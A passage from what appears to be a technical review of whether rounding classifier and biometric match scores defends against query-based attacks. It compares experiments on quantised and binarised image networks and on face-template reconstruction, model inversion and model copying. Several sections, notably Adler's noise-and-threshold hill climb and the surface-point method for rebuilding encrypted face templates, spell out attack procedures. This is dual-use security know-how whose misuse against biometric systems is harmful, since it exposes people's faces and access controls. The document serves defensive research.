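Legitimate users may also need a classifier's scores. *Random Logit Scaling* gives two examples: systems that detect unfamiliar inputs often look for a small gap between the two leading classes, and medical applications may act only on confident predictions. A defence that changes the scores can break both, even if it keeps every predicted class the same.

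Suppose a clinic sends every prediction with less than 95% confidence to a doctor. At 8 bits, rounding changes each confidence by at most 0.002, so the rule still works. At 4 bits, a returned value of 0.933 can stand for any confidence between 0.900 and 0.967, so the clinic can't tell which predictions fall below its limit. At 2 bits, every confidence above 0.833 is returned as 1. The clinic would have to either accept many predictions it wanted a doctor to check or send every picture to the doctor.

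Coarse scores also hide the less likely labels. At 2 bits, a class needs a probability of at least one sixth to get a nonzero score, so a user who wants the five most likely labels for a photograph will often get only one or two.

Rounding changes the scores modestly compared with the designed defences. For the four-class example with probabilities of 0.62, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.03, the absolute changes add up to 0.004 at 8 bits, 0.07 at 4 bits and 0.22 at 2 bits. Over 1,000 ImageNet pictures, Javeri and colleagues measured an average total change of 0.58 for their own defence, 0.33 for random scaling and 0.28 for the sine defence. The comparison is rough because the total depends on the number of classes and the model's confidence.

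The size of the change is also a poor guide to its usefulness. Chen and colleagues adjust the logits so that the returned confidence stays close to a calibrated value, which they obtain by dividing the original logits by a constant fitted on separate images. *Random Logit Scaling* reports that the sine defence lowered the calibration error of the CIFAR-10 network from 0.0268 to 0.0220, while random scaling raised it to between 0.040 and 0.045 on average. A service that rounds its scores could also calibrate them first. The user would keep nearly all of the benefit at 8 bits but lose most of it at 2 bits, because calibrated scores of 0.85 and 0.99 would both be returned as 1.

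## Experiments on networks run in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic

Costa and Pinto found a much larger effect than Aithal and Li did. When they converted a CIFAR-10 network to 8-bit arithmetic, two of their three score-based attacks hardly lowered its accuracy, although both had worked with the same settings on the floating-point original. But the conversion rounds the input, the weights, the intermediate results and the scores at once, and any of these roundings could have stopped the attacks.

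### Three small networks at three precisions

Costa and Pinto study networks for microcontrollers, cheap single-core chips with little memory. They use three image classifiers, the first of which is a ResNet-8 that sorts CIFAR-10 pictures into ten classes. The other two are DS-CNNs, a compact type of network. One decides whether a 96-by-96-pixel photograph shows a person (the Visual Wake Words dataset), and the other assigns photographs of coffee plants to four classes of disease.

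Each network was trained in 32-bit floating point and converted to 16-bit and 8-bit integers without retraining, using the rules of TensorFlow Lite Micro, a version of TensorFlow for microcontrollers. The conversion lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points at 8 bits and that of the other two networks by at most 0.3.

All the attacks were untargeted. ZOO and two versions of Square Attack received the class probabilities, while Boundary Attack and GeoDA received only the predicted class. Costa and Pinto tuned each attack on the floating-point network, aiming to push its accuracy below random guessing, but often did not succeed. They reused the same settings at 16 and 8 bits. The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

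| Attack | Float-32 | Int-16 | Int-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| ZOO | 24.7% | 72.0% | 87.5% |
| Square Attack, $p = 2$ | 47.3% | 46.6% | 67.8% |
| Square Attack, $p = \infty$ | 6.1% | 16.4% | 82.3% |
| Boundary Attack (label only) | 7.7% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| GeoDA (label only) | 11.0% | 22.0% | 13.0% |

At 8 bits, ZOO returned the original images unchanged. The $p = \infty$ version of Square Attack lowered the floating-point network's accuracy by 82.2 points but the 8-bit network's by only 5.2. The $p = 2$ version was about half as effective on the 8-bit network as on the floating-point one. It concentrates its changes, and altered single colour values by as much as 0.22, while the $p = \infty$ version was limited to 0.015. These larger changes were more likely to alter a rounded score.

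At 16 bits only ZOO performed much worse, as expected from the size of its probes. A 16-bit score between 0 and 1 has a quantisation step of 0.000015, which is roughly the most that ZOO's usual probe should move a score on Aithal and Li's CIFAR-10 network. Changing a whole square of pixels typically moves the score by many steps.

The other two datasets show a similar pattern for the score-based attacks.

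| Dataset and attack | Float-32 | Int-16 | Int-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Wake Words, none | 91.3% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| ZOO | 54.0% | 69.0% | 84.0% |
| Square Attack, $p = 2$ | 45.3% | 42.8% | 64.6% |
| Square Attack, $p = \infty$ | 37.6% | 40.8% | 86.0% |
| Coffee plants, none | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| ZOO | 92.0% | 80.0% | 97.0% |
| Square Attack, $p = 2$ | 34.1% | 35.4% | 65.2% |
| Square Attack, $p = \infty$ | 59.4% | 54.0% | 78.7% |

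ZOO's results on the coffee pictures are an exception, since the attack barely worked on the floating-point network and did better on the 16-bit one. ZOO ran for only ten iterations on pictures with about 150,000 colour values each, which probably affected these results more than the rounding did.

### Adversarial examples the search missed

Costa and Pinto offer two explanations. Images may lie further from the decision boundary in a low-precision network, which would make the network more robust. Alternatively, gradient masking may make the attacker's gradient estimate useless even though adversarial examples still exist nearby. Their transfer tests favour the second explanation. They built adversarial images on the floating-point network, rounded them and gave them to the integer versions. The table compares this with attacking the 8-bit network directly.

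| Dataset and attack | Int-8 accuracy, attacked directly | Int-8 accuracy, transferred pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ZOO | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Square Attack, $p = 2$ | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Square Attack, $p = \infty$ | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Visual Wake Words, ZOO | 84.0% | 64.0% |
| Visual Wake Words, Square Attack, $p = 2$ | 64.6% | 51.7% |
| Visual Wake Words, Square Attack, $p = \infty$ | 86.0% | 67.7% |
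| Coffee plants, ZOO | 97.0% | 92.0% |
| Coffee plants, Square Attack, $p = 2$ | 65.2% | 38.9% |
| Coffee plants, Square Attack, $p = \infty$ | 78.7% | 59.9% |

The transferred pictures did more damage in all nine cases. If the search were working, attacking the network directly should do at least as well as using pictures made for a different network. On CIFAR-10, the transferred $p = \infty$ pictures lowered accuracy by 57.6 points, so at least that share of the test pictures had an adversarial example close by, although rounding may stretch the distance limit slightly, from 0.015 to 0.0157. Square Attack found fewer than a tenth as many when run directly on the network. At 16 bits, both versions of Square Attack did better directly than by transfer on all three datasets.

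The 8-bit network is fragile against a stronger attack. Costa and Pinto ran AutoAttack, which combines white-box attacks with Square Attack, on the floating-point CIFAR-10 network. They limited the change to each value to 0.004, about one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The resulting images cut the 8-bit network's accuracy to 9.8%, whereas Square Attack left it at 82.3% with a limit nearly four times as large.

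Pictures made with DeepFool, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, transferred badly. They cut the floating-point network's accuracy to 6.6% but left the 8-bit network's at 78.4%. Costa and Pinto take this as a sign that the decision boundary has moved further away. But DeepFool's changes averaged about 0.001 per altered colour value, which is less than half a brightness step, so rounding the input would erase many of them even if the boundary had not moved.

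To test for masking directly, Costa and Pinto estimated gradients on CIFAR-10 by finite differences and counted the zeros. On average, 70.2% of the entries were zero for the floating-point network, 72.7% at 16 bits and 88.2% at 8 bits. The share of entries that could guide an attack therefore fell from 29.8% in floating point to 11.8% at 8 bits. This is evidence of masking at 8 bits, but it can't explain why ZOO did poorly at 16 bits. The 16-bit network gave the attacker almost as many nonzero entries as the floating-point network, yet accuracy under attack rose from 24.7% to 72.0%. The nonzero entries must have been misleading, perhaps because some were far too large. Costa and Pinto suggest that the estimate can become very large when a probe crosses a rounding threshold, but their count of zeros doesn't test this.

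They also suggest that conversion changes the gradient's direction. They converted the integer networks back to floating point and compared their gradients with those of the original networks. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients was 0.99 for the coffee network and 0.00 for the other two, at both 8 and 16 bits. A cosine of zero means that the gradients are perpendicular, so following one makes almost no progress on the other network. Yet AutoAttack's CIFAR-10 images, built mainly with the floating-point gradient, reduced accuracy to 7.1% on the floating-point network and 8.0% on the 16-bit one. Transfer this close to perfect is hard to reconcile with perpendicular gradients, so the zeros may come from the way the comparison was set up.

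### Probes that vanish at the input

In the 8-bit format that Google specifies, the network's inputs are integers from −128 to 127. If these cover the pixel range from 0 to 1, they have the same spacing as the pixel values in an ordinary image file, and rounding removes ZOO's original probe of 0.0001, as it would in a saved file. Both queries in each pair then give the network the same input, so ZOO would never change the original picture, whatever the output precision.

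This fits what happened on CIFAR-10, although Costa and Pinto don't list the probe size among their settings for ZOO. It doesn't fit Visual Wake Words, where ZOO lowered the accuracy of the 8-bit network from 91% to 84%. Those pictures may have started between grid values, for instance after resizing, or the probe may have been larger. The figure of 88.2% zeros at 8 bits doesn't fit either, because a probe of 0.0001 from a picture on the grid would have produced 100%.

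Rounding the input can't explain why Square Attack failed. Its limit of 0.015 is 3.8 brightness steps, which rounds to 4. The distortion figures are consistent with this, since the altered values in the 8-bit CIFAR-10 attacks moved by 0.0156 on average, almost exactly four steps.

### Rounding inside the network

Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, tested rounding only inside the network. They left the input layer and the last layer in full precision, so the attacker received ordinary floating-point scores. In one set of networks they rounded only the weights, to between 1 and 4 bits. In another they also rounded the activations, the values that one layer passes to the next. Unlike Costa and Pinto, they trained the networks with the rounding in place.

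The experiments used ZOO and SPSA to attack 1,000 pictures per dataset. SPSA is a finite-difference attack that, like NES, shifts all the pixels at once. Its probe shifted each pixel by 0.01, while ZOO's probe changes only one value, usually by a hundredth of that amount. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| What is rounded | No attack | ZOO | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% | 0% | 0% |
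| Weights, 1 to 4 bits | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Weights and activations, 1 bit | 79% | 56% | 16% |
| Weights and activations, 2 bits | 87% | 83% | 0% |
| Weights and activations, 3 bits | 88% | 76% | 0% |
| Weights and activations, 4 bits | 88% | 73% | 0% |

Rounding the weights gave no protection. Rounding the activations as well stopped ZOO on most pictures, but SPSA still succeeded every time at 2 bits or more. With rounded activations, accuracy on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, was between 82% and 94% under ZOO. Under SPSA, it was 40% at 1 bit and between 4% and 14% at higher precisions.

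Rounding the activations can make an estimated slope zero or far too large. Suppose an internal value equals the brightness of one pixel, and the last layer multiplies it by 2 to produce a logit, so the true slope is 2. If the network rounds the internal value to 2 bits, it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, with a threshold at 0.5 between the middle two. At a brightness of 0.4, a probe of 0.0001 in either direction leaves the rounded value at 1/3, so the estimated slope is zero. At 0.5, the two queries give 1/3 and 2/3, so the logit changes by 0.667 over a distance of 0.0002, and the estimated slope is about 3,300. Bernhard and colleagues describe both effects. Rounding the weights doesn't cause them, because a network with coarse weights still responds continuously to its input.

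The attacker can therefore see ties even when the network returns full-precision scores. In Costa and Pinto's experiment, rounding the input or the activations could have stopped ZOO before the score reached the output, so ZOO's 87.5% is no evidence that coarse scores protect a network.

White-box attacks confirmed that the networks remained vulnerable. Bernhard and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with a straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. The attack left at most 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 6% on SVHN, even with activations of 1 to 4 bits.

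ZOO's few successes needed much smaller changes than its attacks on the floating-point network. At 2 bits the average distortion was 0.13 in Euclidean length, compared with 0.72 without rounding. Bernhard and colleagues also infer that the loss is smooth around those pictures and that ZOO estimates its slope well. But these averages include only successful attacks. ZOO succeeded on every picture on the floating-point network, including the difficult ones, whereas at 2 bits it may have succeeded only on pictures that were already next to the decision boundary.

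### The 8-bit score itself

The rounding of the output depends on the format of the softmax layer. Google's *LiteRT 8 位量化规范*, the Chinese edition of its 8-bit specification, fixes the scale of the softmax output at 1/256 and the zero point at −128. For a returned integer $q$, the score is therefore

$$p = \frac{q + 128}{256}$$

The quantisation step is 0.0039, almost the same as for the 8-bit quantiser used so far, but the largest integer, 127, stands for a score of 0.9961, so the format can't represent 1. If the chip rounds to the nearest permitted value, it returns every true score above 0.9941 as 0.9961. For the earlier quantiser, whose permitted values run from 0 to 1, the threshold was 0.998. An untargeted attack on a confident prediction therefore has to lower the true class's score further before the returned score changes.

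Suppose the true class starts at 0.9999, which is a log-odds of 9.2. Its returned score doesn't change until the log-odds fall below 5.1. Until then, all the other classes together have a probability below 0.006, and any class below 0.002 is returned as zero. Square Attack accepts only strict improvements, so it will keep rejecting useful squares unless a single square covers most of that distance. This would explain its results on CIFAR-10. The $p = \infty$ version makes small changes and would fail to move the returned scores on most pictures, while the $p = 2$ version would move them more often because its local changes are stronger.

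The logits that enter the softmax layer are also 8-bit integers, so the network rounds twice. If the logits range from −10 to 10, rounding the softmax output is coarser than rounding the logits only for probabilities below about 0.05 or above about 0.95. Attacks on confident predictions start at these probabilities.

Converting the integers back to decimals before returning them doesn't restore the lost detail. Keeping the format secret doesn't help much either. Anyone can look up the scale and zero point for a softmax output in this format, although Costa and Pinto assume that the score-based attacker doesn't know them.

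One could test how much the output rounding contributes by repeating Square Attack on the same 8-bit network with its last layer and softmax computed in floating point. If accuracy under attack fell from 82.3% to near the 16-bit network's 16.4%, the rounding of the scores would be the main cause of the difference.

### Binarised networks as a partial control

Binarised networks come close to that experiment. They restrict weights and activations to +1 and −1, so their internal rounding is far coarser than at 8 bits. Bernhard and colleagues kept the last layer of theirs in full precision, so it returned floating-point scores, as do other binarised networks that follow this practice. Even a binarised last layer would not make the scores very coarse. In ResNet-18, for example, the last layer adds up 512 terms, and if each is +1 or −1, the sum can take 513 different values.

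*ARBiBench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attacked ResNet-18 networks binarised in seven ways and compared them with the floating-point version. Every attack in the table could change each colour value by up to 0.03. Square Attack had 5,000 queries per picture and the others had 10,000. NATTACK, a score-based attack, searches for a distribution of pictures around the original that are likely to fool the network. Boundary Attack and Evolutionary use only the predicted labels. The figures are accuracy under attack as a share of accuracy without an attack, and the ranges cover the seven binarisation methods.

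| Attack | CIFAR-10, float | CIFAR-10, binarised | ImageNet, float | ImageNet, binarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 58.5% | 51.5–57.6% | 32.2% | 48.1–58.5% |
| NATTACK | 7.1% | 1.3–15.9% | 0.3% | 1.5–5.4% |
| Square Attack | 18.2% | 17.5–28.4% | 0.1% | 1.5–10.4% |
| Boundary Attack | 63.7% | 68.1–74.8% | 79.3% | 66.6–71.9% |
| Evolutionary | 37.8% | 78.5–81.7% | 49.5% | 79.1–84.0% |

Square Attack worked almost as well on the binarised CIFAR-10 networks as on the floating-point one, and on ImageNet it cut accuracy to at most about a tenth of its original value. Extreme rounding of weights and activations therefore doesn't stop a random search that makes large changes. This suggests that the obstacle to Square Attack in Costa and Pinto's test was the 8-bit scores, since rounding the inputs left the attack's changes intact.

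However, the two results aren't directly comparable, because Zhao, Zhang and colleagues allowed twice the distortion and five times as many queries as Costa and Pinto for the $p = \infty$ attack, and they trained their networks in binarised form instead of converting them after training. With a distortion limit of 0.015 and 1,000 queries, Square Attack might have performed poorly on the binarised networks too.

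The results for SPSA, the weakest of the three score-based attacks, are harder to interpret. It did slightly better against every binarised network than against the floating-point one on CIFAR-10, but clearly worse on ImageNet. Bernhard and colleagues had used SPSA under the same limit to reduce a binarised CIFAR-10 network to 16% accuracy, so the attack's settings and the choice of network evidently matter a lot.

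Zhao, Zhang and colleagues attribute the somewhat greater resistance of binarised networks to their reliance on smaller regions of the picture, which an attacker without access to the network is less likely to hit. They infer this reliance from maps of the pixels that contribute most to a prediction, and their explanation doesn't involve gradients. White-box attacks suggest that the resistance isn't real robustness on CIFAR-10, where the floating-point network kept 32% of its accuracy on average over five such attacks and the binarised ones kept between 6% and 21%. On ImageNet, though, the binarised networks also did better against white-box attacks, so some of their resistance there may be genuine.

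### What the hard-label attacks achieved

On the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, Boundary Attack reduced accuracy to 6.5% and the $p = \infty$ version of Square Attack reduced it to 82.3%. Costa and Pinto set no distortion limit for the two hard-label attacks, which needed much larger changes at 8 bits, so this gap doesn't show that an attacker is better off ignoring 8-bit scores and using only the label. The table gives the average distortion in Euclidean length.

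| Dataset and attack | Float-32 | Int-16 | Int-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | 0.19 | 0.21 | 1.38 |
| CIFAR-10, GeoDA | 0.77 | 1.72 | 2.08 |
| Coffee plants, Boundary Attack | 7.15 | 8.69 | 25.56 |
| Coffee plants, GeoDA | 5.09 | 7.67 | 31.51 |

The $p = \infty$ version of Square Attack can change each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values by at most 0.015, so it can't change the whole picture by more than 0.83 in Euclidean length. The other version had a limit of 1. At 8 bits, the average change made by Boundary Attack is larger than both. If Costa and Pinto had counted only pictures within those limits, accuracy under Boundary Attack would have been higher than 6.5%, possibly much higher.

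Costa and Pinto see the growth in Boundary Attack's distortion from 0.19 to 1.38 as evidence that pictures lie further from the decision boundary at 8 bits, but their own AutoAttack result contradicts this. AutoAttack's pictures had an average distortion of 0.17, or at most about 0.22 after rounding, and they reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy to 9.8%. The boundary is therefore no more than about 0.2 away for most CIFAR-10 pictures, and Boundary Attack failed to get that close. It starts from a heavily distorted picture that the network already misclassifies and approaches the original in small steps, and rounding the input may erase the smallest steps.

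The two hard-label attacks reduced accuracy on the coffee pictures to 4.5% or less at every precision. On Visual Wake Words, neither attack lowered accuracy, which stayed at 91.3% in floating point and 91.0% at 16 and 8 bits. Rounding was not the cause, since the attacks also failed on the floating-point network.

Boundary Attack was also unreliable on 8-bit networks that had been retrained to resist attacks. Costa and Pinto retrained the CIFAR-10 network in four ways before converting it. In three of the four cases, Boundary Attack still worked on the floating-point version, leaving between 4.5% and 18.5% accuracy, but it left between 79.5% and 83.5% at 8 bits. GeoDA did not have the same problem. On the 8-bit network retrained by defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's probabilities, GeoDA left 3% accuracy and Boundary Attack left 80%.

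Attackers gained far more from scores than from labels on binarised networks under the same distortion limit. On CIFAR-10, the label-based Evolutionary attack left these networks with about 80% of their accuracy after 10,000 queries, while the score-based Square Attack left them with 17.5% to 28.4% after 5,000.

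## Earlier tests of rounding: face matchers, model inversion and model copying

Rounding scores to stop a search predates score-based attacks on image classifiers. In 2001, sixteen years before ZOO, the BioAPI Consortium recommended it in its specification of a common software interface for fingerprint, face and iris recognition. Researchers later tested it against model inversion, which reconstructs private data, such as a person's face, from a model's answers, and model copying, which uses those answers to duplicate the model.

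### Hill climbing on match scores

A biometric matcher compares a new image with a template, a compact record of the features it found when the person enrolled. It returns a match score that rises with their similarity, and the system lets the person in if the score passes a threshold. *Hill-climbing and brute-force attacks on biometric systems* (Martinez-Diaz, Fierrez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2006) describes an attack in which the attacker submits a random template, changes it a little at a time and keeps a change only when the score rises, until the score passes the threshold.

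Square Attack follows the same rule, except that it lowers a loss instead of raising a score. The target person corresponds to the target class. But the matcher returns only one number, so the attacker can't use a margin loss, which also needs a rival's score.

Hill climbing, which Soutar and colleagues described in 1999, threatened privacy as well as access control. Many vendors claimed that nobody could recreate an image from a template, and organisations used this claim to reassure citizens and employees whose faces or fingerprints they stored. Adler (2004) points out in *Images can be regenerated from quantized biometric match score data* that hill climbing undermines this claim, because its final image resembles the enrolled one.

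The BioAPI specification recommended rounding as a defence. According to a passage quoted in Adler's talk slides, returning only discrete score increments "eliminates this method of attack". A matcher that follows the recommendation rounds each score to the nearest value in a preselected sequence, as Adler explains in *Reconstruction of source images from quantized biometric match score data*. Most small changes to the image then do not change the score.

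### How Adler got round the rounding

Adler agrees that ordinary hill climbing fails on rounded scores. His modified attack deliberately degrades part of the image to bring the score close to a rounding threshold, where a small improvement can change the rounded score.

The attacker prepares by collecting photographs of other people's faces and computing eigenfaces from them, which are the main patterns by which those faces differ. Adding a multiple of an eigenface changes a picture in a way that keeps it roughly face-like. Adler used the 100 most important eigenfaces. He also cut each into quadrants with softened edges, so that he could change one quarter of the picture at a time. The attack starts from whichever photograph in a random selection matches the target best, and repeats these steps:

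1. Pick an eigenface and a quadrant at random.
2. Add random noise to the diagonally opposite quadrant. Find, by repeated halving, the smallest amount of noise that lowers the returned score by one level.
3. With the noise in place, add 15 different multiples of the eigenface to the chosen quadrant, including zero, and query each version.
4. Keep the multiple with the highest returned score, and apply it to the picture without the noise.

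Suppose the matcher rounds to whole numbers and the current picture has a true score of 7.30, which the matcher returns as 7. A change that raises the true score by 0.05 leaves the returned score at 7. The attacker now adds noise until the true score falls to 6.49, which the matcher returns as 6. The same change then raises the true score to 6.54, and the returned score goes back up to 7. The attacker keeps the change and removes the noise, which gives the picture a true score of 7.35.

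This works only if the gain of 0.05 remains after the noise is removed. Adler argues that it does because biometric algorithms "sum up" matching characteristics, so changes in different quadrants are roughly independent.

He tested the attack on a commercial face matcher with five randomly chosen target images. Match scores have no fixed scale, so he converted each score into a confidence, the probability that two images with that score show the same person. The table shows the results for a representative image.

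| Gap between returned scores | Confidence at the start | Confidence at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (practically unrounded) | 0.229 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.229 | 0.997 |
| 1.0 | 0.229 | 0.978 |

All five images ended above 95%, even at the coarsest setting. Each run took about two hours on an ordinary computer of the time and used 135,000 comparisons over 3,000 rounds, or 45 per round. Fifteen of those 45 were for the trial changes, and most of the rest were presumably for finding the right amount of noise.

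Rounding did slow the climb, and at the coarsest setting the remaining doubt was 2.2% instead of 0.2%. Adler concedes that the image regenerated at that setting would not get past a system that wrongly accepts 1% of impostors, but says such coarse scores are also much less useful to legitimate applications. He expects more rounds and more eigenfaces to improve the result.

Getting past a system that lax takes much less effort anyway. If it accepts one impostor in a hundred, an attacker with a collection of face photographs needs about a hundred attempts on average. Against such a system, hill climbing is mainly useful for finding out what the target looks like, but Adler acknowledges in his slides that the regenerated images don't look much like the originals, though they reflect important features.

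The coarsest setting was also fairly fine compared with 2-bit scores. According to Adler, one level changed the confidence by at most 10.6%. If confidence is a logistic function of the match score, one level changes the log-odds by about 0.43. The climb in confidence from 0.229 to 0.978 would then cross about twelve levels, whereas a 2-bit probability has only three thresholds. The starting score was also well inside the scale, while on CIFAR-10 the score of a typical target class is initially rounded to zero.

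Adler's result still matters for attacks on classifiers, because he had only one rounded score to guide his search. Aithal and Li expect cross-entropy attacks, which also use only one score when targeted, to fail under coarse rounding. Adler shows that a search guided by one rounded score can succeed if the attacker moves the score to a rounding threshold before each test.

His method would suit an untargeted attack on a confident classifier quite well. The classifier returns a score of 1 for the true class, and noise in one corner of the picture would push the underlying score down to the first threshold. The attacker could then test changes elsewhere and remove the noise before the next round. The noise could be strong because the distortion limit applies only to the final picture. In a targeted attack, the target class's score would first have to rise from zero, and random noise is unlikely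 to raise it.

The last step is doubtful. A deep network combines evidence from all over a picture, so a change that helps while one corner is full of noise may do nothing once that corner is clean. An attacker could check for this only through the same rounded scores.

Adler (2005) also ran the same hill climber against biometric encryption, in which a person's image unlocks a secret key and the system stores no ordinary template. Adler constructed a match score by counting how many elements of the stored table matched, so the score was discrete by nature and could only be a whole number.

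### Searches that use only the ranking

Other hill-climbing attacks may need less help. The attack in *Hill-Climbing Attack to an Eigenface-Based Face Verification System*, by Galbally, Fierrez and colleagues, draws 25 artificial faces per round from a statistical model of faces, keeps the five with the highest match scores and shifts the model towards them. With exact scores, it broke into 86% of 200 accounts after an average of 4,275 comparisons. At the match threshold used, guessing would have taken about 10,000. The same 28 accounts resisted nearly every version of the attack, and later photographs of their owners also failed to match them.

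Galbally and colleagues did not round the scores, but their attack uses the scores only to rank the 25 faces. Early on, those faces differ much more than two neighbouring pictures in Adler's attack do, so ties between rounded scores should be rarer. As the model narrows around the target, the faces become more alike and ties should become common, so coarse scores would probably hurt this attack most near the end.

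### Reconstructing a face by solving equations

Mohanty, Sarkar and Kasturi (2007), in *From Scores to Face Templates*, calculated the target's template instead of searching for it step by step. They compared a set of other people's faces with the template and treated each match score as a distance. With enough distances, they could locate the target among the known faces, as one can find a position from its distances to landmarks, and rebuild the template from that location. With scores rounded at three levels, the probability of breaking in was 69%, 68% and 49%.

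These figures fall much more gently than we would expect from a search prone to ties, probably because the faces are far apart and their scores differ by many rounding steps. Rounding shifts each distance slightly instead of hiding differences entirely, and the shifts partly cancel over many distances.

Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2025), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, attack systems that keep every template encrypted, even during comparison, and return only "accept" or "reject". This output is a match score rounded to one bit, the coarsest rounding possible. Their attacker can submit any 512-number feature vector directly, without needing a photograph that produces it.

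The system accepts a vector $q$ if it lies within a distance $T$ of the stored template $f$. The accepted vectors therefore fill a ball with $f$ at its centre, and the attacker has to find the centre:

1. Try the feature vectors of other people's photographs until the system accepts one by mistake. At a false-match rate of 1%, this takes 100 attempts on average.
2. From the accepted vector, go a distance $2T$ in a random direction. The end point is certain to lie outside the ball.
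3. Close in on the surface between the inside and outside points by 20 halvings, with one query each. This gives a point $q_i$ almost exactly on the surface.
4. Do the same in 513 random directions.
5. Solve for $f$.

All the surface points are equally far from the centre, so $\|f - q_i\|^2 = \|f - q_j\|^2$ for any two of them. Multiplying this out gives

$$2 f \cdot (q_i - q_j) = \|q_i\|^2 - \|q_j\|^2$$

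Both $T$ and the squared length of $f$ cancel, leaving a linear equation. Using 513 surface points gives 512 such equations, one for each unknown number in the template.

Rahimi and colleagues compared several attacks on templates from two widely used face-recognition networks, ArcFace and FaceNet. The last column gives the squared distance between the reconstructed template and the real one. The maximum squared distance that the systems accepted ranged from 0.97 to 1.44.

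| What the system returns | Method | Queries | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact squared distance | Solving equations | 513 | practically 0 |
| Exact squared distance | Hill climbing | 4,000 | 0.32–0.33 |
| Accept or reject | Averaging wrongly accepted faces | 10,360–11,260 | 0.30–0.49 |
| Accept or reject | Surface points and equations | 10,360–11,260 | at most 0.00007 |

The equation method needed 20 to 22 times as many queries when the answer was cut from an exact number to one bit. Most of that increase comes from the 20 halvings, which measure each surface point to about 20 binary digits, one digit per query. Hill climbing with exact scores still did far worse than the equation method with single bits, so for this problem, knowing the shape of the accepted region helped more than having precise scores.

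Rahimi and colleagues turned templates into pictures by searching an image generator for a face with the same features. When they used the accept-or-reject answers, between 99% and 100% of the faces passed the system they had attacked. Between 34% and 80% passed when tested against a different photograph of the same person on a different recognition network.

An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier can copy the halving step but not the equations, because the classifier accepts pictures rather than feature vectors, and the region of pictures it assigns to a class has no known simple shape. From a point on the region's edge, the attacker learns where the edge is in one direction but little about where it is in others.

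### Model inversion

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, applied a similar search to face classifiers. Their attacker knows only a person's name and uses gradient descent over about 10,000 pixel values to search for the picture that gets the model's highest confidence for that name. Fredrikson and colleagues showed the reconstructions to people recruited online and asked them to pick the person out of a line-up. For the simplest model, participants overall were right in more than 80% of cases, and skilled participants in nearly 95%.

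They then found that rounding the reported confidence can "drastically reduce" the attack's effectiveness. They conclude that a model's operator can avoid such attacks with hardly any loss of usefulness. They acknowledge that they did not test whether an attacker could adapt to the rounding.

Fredrikson and colleagues measured how badly rounding hurts an attack designed for exact scores. Their result is quite strong evidence of that effect, and it agrees with what ties do to finite-difference attacks. However, it doesn't show how well rounding protects against an attack adapted to it. That gap is important because the BioAPI specification made much the same claim about the protection rounding gives match scores, and Adler's adapted attack contradicted it three years later.

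The result applies to targeted evasion better than most results in this field, since both attacks try to raise one class's score and usually start where that score is low. Inversion is easier in one respect, because its image doesn't have to stay close to an original, so the attacker can take larger steps and cross more thresholds. If the search stalls even then, it will probably also stall under a distortion limit.

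Inversion attacks that don't follow the model's own gradient may respond differently to rounding. *GAMIN* (2019) trains a surrogate, a network that imitates the target, together with a generator that produces pictures for it. It predicts that rounding would make the surrogate less accurate, which could spoil the reconstructions or make the attack fail. But it also suggests that rounding might make the surrogate's boundaries less strict and the generator easier to train. It doesn't measure either effect. More recent inversion attacks, such as *Unstoppable Attack* (2023), need only the predicted label, so rounding the scores could not stop them.

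*FaceLeaks* (2020) tests attacks that infer private information from the outputs of face models adapted from other models. Rounding the outputs to one significant figure did not change the attacks' area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect inference. The AUC stayed at 0.70, 0.68 and 0.62 for the three kinds of output tested.

Rounding to one significant figure preserves small scores better than rounding to a few bits. It turns 0.0012 into 0.001 and 0.0018 into 0.002, whereas an 8-bit quantiser returns both as zero. A targeted attack would still be able to use the target class's score as a guide, because the permitted values get closer together as the score approaches zero. The attacks in *FaceLeaks* also rely on statistics over many outputs, such as how the scores of different classes vary together, so they don't depend on detecting one small change.

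### Model copying

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models from commercial prediction services. The simplest case is logistic regression, a two-class model that computes a weighted sum of the input values and converts it into a probability $p$. Taking the log-odds undoes the conversion:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta$$

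Each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights $w$ and the constant $\beta$. With $d$ input values there are $d + 1$ unknowns, so $d + 1$ random queries are usually enough to recover the model exactly.

Rounding puts an error into each equation, and the size of the error depends on the score. With two decimals, a returned score of 0.50 fixes the log-odds to within 0.02. A returned score of 0.02 leaves them anywhere between −4.18 and −3.66, and a returned score of 0 gives no usable equation. Someone copying a model can choose inputs with scores near 0.5 and collect more equations than there are unknowns, but an evasion attacker has to start from a particular picture, whatever its score.

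Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on softmax regressions, which extend logistic regression to several classes. In *ES Attack*, Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2020) tested it on neural networks. Their attack needs no real training data. It alternates between training a substitute network on the victim model's outputs for artificial pictures and using the substitute to design better pictures for the next round. The table combines both sets of results and converts decimal places into the equivalent number of bits.

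| Decimals | Permitted values | Bits | Softmax regressions (Tramèr and colleagues) | MNIST and KMNIST networks (Yuan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,001 | 16.6 | no effect | no effect |
| 4 | 10,001 | 13.3 | no effect | no effect |
| 3 | 1,001 | 10.0 | weaker | no effect |
| 2 | 101 | 6.7 | weaker | no effect |
| 1 | 11 | 3.5 | not tested | weaker |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | not tested | weaker still, but over 80% accurate |

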